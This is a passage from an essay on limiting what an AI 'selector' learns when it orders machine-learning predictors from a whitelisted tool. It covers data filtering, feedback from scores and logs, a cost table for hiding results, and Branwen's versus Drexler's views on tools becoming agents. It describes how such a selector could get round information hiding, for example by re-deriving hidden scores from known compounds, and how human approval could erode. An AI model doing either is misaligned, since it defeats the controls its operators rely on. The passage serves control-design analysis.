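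Filtering might remove the less worrying grades of knowledge first. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best on precise facts that come from a small share of the documents. If so, filtering, like Drexler's knowledge metering, would work better on measured results, such as which learning rate suits which data, than on theory that a system can derive. A filtered selector could therefore lose much of the matching knowledge that would help it choose, but keep much of the basis for deep expertise. It would probably also lose some diagnostic knowledge, since a lot of what practitioners know about large networks comes from experience and nobody can derive it.

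Removing knowledge can also make a model worse at avoiding or noticing mistakes. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may introduce them in its own work. A selector that no longer understands held-out tests would be worse at noticing data leakage.

A designer could avoid the removal problem by not starting from a general language model. Some scientific models learn from molecular data instead of prose, and their developers already decide what to leave out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose training data exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. A network trained only on crystal structures and measured properties would have no training data about learning rates. It also couldn't process the descriptions on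 a whitelist, so a simpler program would have to fill in the form for it.

### What choosing teaches

Even a selector that starts without machine learning knowledge gets some information back each time it chooses an option. How much it learns depends on what it retains and what the tool returns.

A search method such as CMA-ES keeps very little information. For the 14 hyperparameters in the autoresearch task, its mean, step size and covariance matrix come to 120 numbers. These might reflect that deep networks do well with small batches on this dataset, but not why. This matching knowledge covers a single task and is lost when the program clears its memory at the end of the search.

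A selector that remembers results across tasks builds the kind of record that meta-learning uses. After a hundred orders, it may have learned that a certain kind of model usually does best on small, noisy datasets, and it can use this on the next order. This is also matching knowledge, but it is broader and it lasts. Language models can learn this way without changing their parameters, as the largest one did in the ridge test.

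Whether it stops at matching knowledge depends on the selector. A lookup program will never go further, but a system built to do science could request ten predictors that differ only in their learning rate, see where the error starts to rise, repeat this on a larger dataset and form a theory about the cause. It would then be acquiring diagnostic knowledge from scores alone. A three-digit score carries at most ten bits, so a hundred of them carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text. A good scientist can learn a lot from a few well-chosen measurements, so having this little data doesn't limit what the system could conclude.

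A language model that reads logs and explanations receives far more information. A log that gives the loss at 1,000 steps of one run can hold ten times as much information as those hundred scores, and the words in it matter even more. A line such as "loss diverged, halving the learning rate" identifies a problem, its likely cause and a cure, which is diagnostic knowledge that the model can use directly. Error messages often quote the code that failed, and enough of them would begin to convey constructive knowledge. The experiment with abstracts in the prompt suggests that careful filtering beforehand would offer little protection, because the filtered models could use what they had just read.

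Knowledge of this kind lasts only while the text stays in the prompt, unless the system can save notes or its developers later train it on its own transcripts. If they did train it that way, they could try to make it unlearn the unwanted part after each round of training. But Barez and colleagues note that repeated unlearning does cumulative damage, because each round of unlearning starts from a model that the previous round made worse. Restarting the selector from a saved state, as Drexler proposed in 2015, avoids this damage.

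### What it costs to hide the results

The obvious remedies are to keep the search state inside the tool, return only the finished predictor, and discard the logs. Each can require extra trials, and a hypothetical example shows roughly how many.

Suppose the electrolyte system places 100 orders. An order takes 59 trials if the tool starts from nothing and ten if it can start from past results. Ten of the 100 predictors are too inaccurate, and each needs one of three fixes: a different dataset, a different search space or more measurements. A selector that sees a full report can identify the right fix, so it repeats the order once. Without the report, it tries the fixes in random order and needs two repeats on average. Five trials also crash, and somebody has to find out why, which means running them again if the logs are gone. In the table, each arrangement adds to the ones above it.

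| Arrangement | Trials for 100 orders | Time at ten minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| The selector sees everything | 1,100 | 7.6 days |
| The tool keeps the search state and past results to itself | 1,100 | 7.6 days |
| The tool returns only the finished predictor | 1,200 | 8.3 days |
| The tool discards its logs | 1,205 | 8.4 days |
| The tool also erases past results after every order | 7,085 | 49 days |

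Keeping the search state inside the tool requires no extra trials, because the search already runs there. Erasing past results would be by far the most expensive step, adding \$588 million at \$100,000 a trial, and it is unnecessary as long as the selector can't read those results.

In this example, returning only the predictor requires 100 trials that the tool could avoid by naming the field that needs to change. Doing so would reveal at most 1.6 bits ($\log_2 3$) per failed order.

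However, this remedy hides less than it seems to, because the selector can work out the score by testing the predictor on compounds whose conductivity it already knows. If the selector also picked the configuration, it can record the configuration with its score. To keep the selector from linking the two, the tool would have to pick the configuration and keep it secret, leaving the selector to choose the data and describe what it needs. The tool should also run the predictor itself and return only predictions with their expected error, because the predictor's file would show what kind of model it contains.

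Discarding logs costs little when trials are short, but at \$100,000 a trial the five reruns would cost \$500,000. Discarding the logs would also destroy the evidence people need to check what the selector has been ordering. Sending the logs to the operators but not to the selector avoids both problems and requires no extra trials.

### Whether choosing turns a tool into an agent

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a reason to doubt that such limits would last. A tool AI only answers questions and people act on the answers, while an agent AI acts by itself. Branwen expects agents to win partly because customers want things done, not just advice. Branwen also makes the more unusual claim that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose which examples to learn from, how fast to learn, its hyperparameters and its architecture will do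 better than one that has to take them as given.

Choosing data gives the clearest gain. Suppose a property changes sharply at some temperature, and the system must find that temperature to within 1% of the range. It needs on the order of 100 measurements at random temperatures, but only seven if it can choose each one to halve the remaining range. Branwen cites theoretical results of this form, in which the number of examples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

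The essay also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so the option to act can't make it worse, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, which is a demanding condition. In the experiments by Rodrigues and colleagues, an LLM free to improve on a default configuration gained nothing on test data.

All three fields on the electrolyte system's form correspond to choices on Branwen's list, so filling it in is a modest form of agency. But the form excludes most of the actions Branwen has in mind. The selector can pick a dataset but can't ask for the most informative new measurement, search the internet for better examples or design an architecture. It may not lose much. Branwen mentions that joining the shorter of two queues picked at random brings almost all the benefit of comparing queues, and comparing more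 adds little. If choosing models were similar, a short list would capture most of the gain. Queues are a distant analogy, but the strong results from single defaults also suggest this.

Branwen also imagines a service to which users upload a dataset and a measure of loss in money. A network that has learned from thousands of earlier tasks then chooses the architecture and hyperparameters. Branwen cites Google's tuning service, Vizier, as a step in this direction. The whitelist's tool would be much the same if it kept all the search state and past results internal, and the learning would then build up in the tool. That seems acceptable if the tool is a fixed program like TPE with a table of old scores. If the tool is a general learner, the designers have only moved the expertise into a second AI system, which would need its own restrictions.

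The economic half of the argument applies more to the people who run the whitelist than to the selector. Branwen points out that if human checks take up half of a process's time, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. An engineer who needs a week to approve a new kind of model would hold up a system that can train one in ten hours. As the system improves, the people running it will be more tempted to let it approve its own entries, which would eliminate the whitelist.

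Drexler takes the opposite view in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In his services model, AI development consists of many separate tasks, each of which specialised systems can automate. AI technology can then improve AI technology across the whole collection of services, without any single agent having to rewrite itself. Agents are only one kind of product the services can deliver. Drexler also argues that optimising an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. Applied to the whitelist, this means the tool could become steadily better at training conductivity predictors while the system that orders them stays the same.

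Drexler's account answers the suggestion that a system has to become its own developer to benefit from progress in AI. It doesn't show that the selector would learn nothing from its orders, because he describes how development could be organised, not what a customer learns from it. He also acknowledges that the same services could make dangerous agents easier to build. A better tool therefore does more harm if the selector finds a way to use it without the form.

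Neither argument depends much on the length of the list. Branwen's argument relies on feedback, and a selector gets almost none if it submits one form, gets predictions back and starts afresh the next time. With the same list, a selector that places a hundred orders, keeps the scores and can ask for new entries gets a good deal of feedback.
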